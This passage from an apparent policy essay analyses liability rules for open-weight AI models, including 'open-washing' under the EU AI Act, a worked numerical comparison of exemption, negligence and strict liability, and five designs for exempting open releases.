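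There is more evidence that people can remove safeguards from open models than evidence that these models have caused great harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. Models have become much more capable since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and attributes the danger to highly motivated attackers. According to Tse and colleagues, these attackers also need substantial computing power to run and retrain the largest models.

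Tse and colleagues also list safety benefits of open releases. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, and security teams can run open models on their own servers during an attack. A rule that stopped all open releases would therefore make some safety work impossible.

### Would restricting access make matters worse?

Gomes argues that restricting open models may reduce safety by sending users to places where nobody can observe them. Someone who can't legally download a model may use an unauthorised copy or a foreign provider. Countries without large data centres would lose one of the few ways to build their own AI services, while well-funded criminals would find another way to get access.

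The evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade bans, but they don't measure how many dangerous users would give up if the newest model were available only through a monitored service.

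Gomes's argument is also weaker against liability than against a ban, because an author facing liability may still publish after taking more care or buying insurance. He lists product liability for people who deploy modified models as one useful safeguard, though he notes that liability rules do little about non-commercial misuse.

### Companies that claim more openness than they offer

If openness reduces a company's legal duties, some companies will be just open enough to qualify. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, which gives companies a considerable incentive to do this.

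Their taxonomy sorts the methods by whether a company tries to escape the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions or move into a less regulated category. The exemption methods matter most here. One is "open-washing", in which a company claims to be open but withholds documentation, limits access through sign-up forms or attaches a restrictive licence. It might also publish a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, or leave out the safety tools that others need to use it lawfully.

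A company could misuse the research exemption by labelling product development as research and keeping the results secret. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules.

Some of these methods no longer work. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published a month after the taxonomy, rule out many restrictive licences. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry lists downloadable weights under Tencent's own licence. If that licence excludes European users, as the one for Hunyuan Image 3.0 does, the model can't qualify for the exemption. But very high running costs alone would not disqualify a model.

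Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways. They show what the law permits, which is useful to legislators but doesn't prove that most open releases are insincere.

The suspicion can hurt volunteers even if it is unfair to them. The Hansen Partnership post argues that the public used to see the no-warranty clause as protection for individual programmers and now sees it as a way for large technology companies to evade liability. An exemption that covers those companies would strengthen that impression and make it harder to defend protection for people like Lena.

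### A model with numbers

A simple calculation shows when each liability rule works. Suppose a release is worth 100 (say, in thousands of euros) to its users and 5 to its author, who gains some reputation and enjoyment. It is also expected to cause harm of 20 to other people. The author can take care, for example by testing the model and filtering its training data, which costs the author 4 and reduces the expected harm to 8.

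Society gains 100 + 5 − 20 = 85 if the author releases the model without care, and 100 + 5 − 4 − 8 = 93 if the author takes care. The careful release is the best outcome, but the author looks only at their own gains and costs:

- Under an exemption, the author keeps 5 without care and only 1 with it, so they release the model without care.
- Under a negligence rule, a careless author has to pay for the harm and ends up with 5 − 20 = −15. A careful author owes nothing and keeps 5 − 4 = 1, so the author releases the model with care.
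- Under strict liability, even a careful author pays for the remaining harm and ends up with 5 − 4 − 8 = −7. The author doesn't release the model, and society loses a gain of 93.

Now suppose the model could help criminals, and the expected harm is 200. Care still removes only 12, so a careful release causes expected harm of 188. Society's net loss from a release is 95 without care and 87 with it, so the model should stay private. But only strict liability stops the release, because an exempt author still gains 5 from it and a careful author under a negligence rule still gains 1.

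| Rule | Harm of 20: what the author does | Gain to society | Harm of 200: what the author does | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Releases without care | 85 | Releases without care | −95 |
| Negligence | Releases with care | 93 | Releases with care | −87 |
| Strict liability | Doesn't release | 0 | Doesn't release | 0 |

Negligence fails in the second case because courts would judge how carefully the author released the model, not whether anyone should have released it. If a court could treat the release itself as careless, as opponents of California's SB 1047 feared, a negligence rule would stop that release too.

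#### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the author can't collect any of the users' 100. Under strict liability a careful author loses 7, so a payment of more than 7 would make the release worthwhile. Companies that sell support or hosting can often earn that much. Strict liability would therefore stop many volunteers while leaving these companies in business, which is a good reason to treat volunteers and companies differently.

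The calculation also changes if an integrator is liable instead of the author. Suppose the integrator earns 40 of the 100 and must pay for all the harm. If the harm is 20, it still gains 20, so it uses the model. It can gain another 7 by paying the author 5 to take care, because that care reduces its liability by 12. Taking care costs the author 4, so the author gains 1. If the harm is 200, the integrator would lose 160, so it does not use the model.

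Exempting the author and making the integrator strictly liable therefore gives the best result in both cases, as long as the integrator's product causes all the harm. If strangers cause the harm with downloaded copies, the integrator pays nothing and the release goes ahead at a loss to society. This is why the EU's approach suits a vision model in a mower much better than it suits a model that could help someone make a weapon.

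A third assumption is that the author can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 20 is a 1% chance of harm of 2,000, and the author owns only 100. The author then expects to lose 1, not 20, and an injured person would recover at most 100. Even under strict liability, the author would gain 4 by releasing the model without care and less than 1 by taking care. Liability doesn't make this author careful unless the law also requires insurance. It may still lead a real volunteer to stop publishing for fear of losing everything.

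The negligence rule may also work less well in practice than the table suggests. The careful author gains only 1, so a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs 60 to defend would deter them even if they were certain to win. The DuPont case suggests that this fear is realistic. The model also assumes that courts know which precautions were worth their cost, but AI developers often disagree about this.

The numbers should include only the harm and benefit that the release adds. If criminals could already do three-quarters of the damage with another model, a release with a harm of 200 would add only 50. But users might also get three-quarters of their benefit from the other model. The release would then be worth 25 to them and 5 to the author, and society would still lose 20. Gomes's argument therefore holds only if criminals find substitutes more easily than legitimate users do.

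Finally, real strict liability is narrower than the model's version, in which the author pays for every harm. Under the EU directive, a criminal's misuse of a working AI model may not count as a defect. American strict liability for designs and warnings works much like negligence, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) confirms, so an American court might allow the release with a harm of 200.

### Five ways to draw the line

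A legislator who wants to protect some open releases must decide whom to exempt and on what conditions. The five main exemption designs have different flaws.

| Design | What it lets through | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial activity test | Dangerous models from volunteers and non-profits | Small firms that earn a little from support, and authors who don't know their status |
| Licence and transparency test | Commercial releases that meet the formal conditions | Authors who restrict dangerous uses or can't publish everything |
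| Steward with light duties | Harm to individuals, since stewards don't have to compensate it | Foundations with little money or legal help |
| Compute or revenue threshold | Small models and cheap modifications of large ones | The few developers above the threshold, including careful ones |
| Safe harbour earned by documentation | Dangerous models with good paperwork | Authors with no time or skill for documentation |

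A commercial activity test, as in the Product Liability Directive, separates authors who can earn money to cover claims from those who can't. In the numerical example, it treats the two releases alike because the author is unpaid in both cases. It handles the smaller risk well if integrators are liable, but it can't stop the larger one. The test is also vague. Legislators could clarify it by adding examples or a small income allowance, so that a few hundred euros from paid support would not make a hobbyist liable.

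The AI Act's licence and transparency test for general-purpose models is easier to check, since anyone can read a licence or see whether the weights are available. But it measures how much a developer shares, not how dangerous the model is or who can pay for injuries. It therefore suits documentation duties but would be a poor basis for an exemption from injury claims.

Even light duties, such as those of stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act, seem to need funding. In Lawson's survey, 17 of 28 stewards (61%) already had a policy for handling security reports, but half wanted financial support and 39% wanted legal help. The sample is too small for firm conclusions. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, proposes that open-source projects voluntarily publish security information for manufacturers while keeping the principle of "no warranties, no liabilities". This could prevent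 accidents without exposing volunteers to claims, but it would not compensate anyone after an accident.

Compute and revenue thresholds, which American legislators prefer, avoid the dispute over what counts as open. Compute roughly indicates the risk of catastrophic misuse but is a poor guide to ordinary accidents, since a blade controlled by a tiny vision model can injure someone. Gomes adds that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so the people who do it stay below any compute threshold. A law can still hold the original developer responsible for modifications it could foresee. A revenue threshold can miss a new company that trains a very capable model before it earns anything.

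A documentation safe harbour gives developers a reason to investigate their own models, but its value depends on its conditions. Chae and colleagues found a model card for 99.6% of the 500 popular models in their study, so a law that required only a card would exempt nearly everyone. Three-quarters of the models had some safety-related content, but it was often a general disclaimer without test methods or known failures. Popularity was not meaningfully related to how thoroughly developers documented governance matters, so legislators can't rely on users to demand better cards.

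The protection can also be narrower than full immunity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers who join a private oversight scheme, but only from tort claims over users' misuse. Their statutory duties would remain. As an alternative, it suggests a presumption in the developer's favour that a claimant could rebut. This would help a careful developer without protecting one whose documentation hides a known danger. In the numerical example, however, good documentation has the same limit as a negligence rule, because it makes the developer careful but doesn't stop a release that is too dangerous even with care.

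The commercial activity test is therefore the best of the five for ordinary injuries, provided that integrators remain strictly liable. The most capable models, identified by a compute threshold, should lose the exemption, whoever publishes the weights and whatever the licence. Above the threshold, the law could require proof of insurance or a regulator's approval before release, since even strict liability fails when the possible damage far exceeds the developer's assets. Few volunteers or universities could afford to train such a model, so this would restrict little open research. Legislators would have to revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less computing.

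If a hobbyist had installed an exempt model in his own mower, someone like Ruth would still have no strict liability claim against anyone. If Lena had been careful and Omar had no money, Ruth would bear the loss herself. In the numerical example, users gain 100 from a release that causes harm of 20, so they could compensate victims in full and still be better off. One way to collect the money would be a small levy on commercial products that contain open models, which would leave Lena free to publish.
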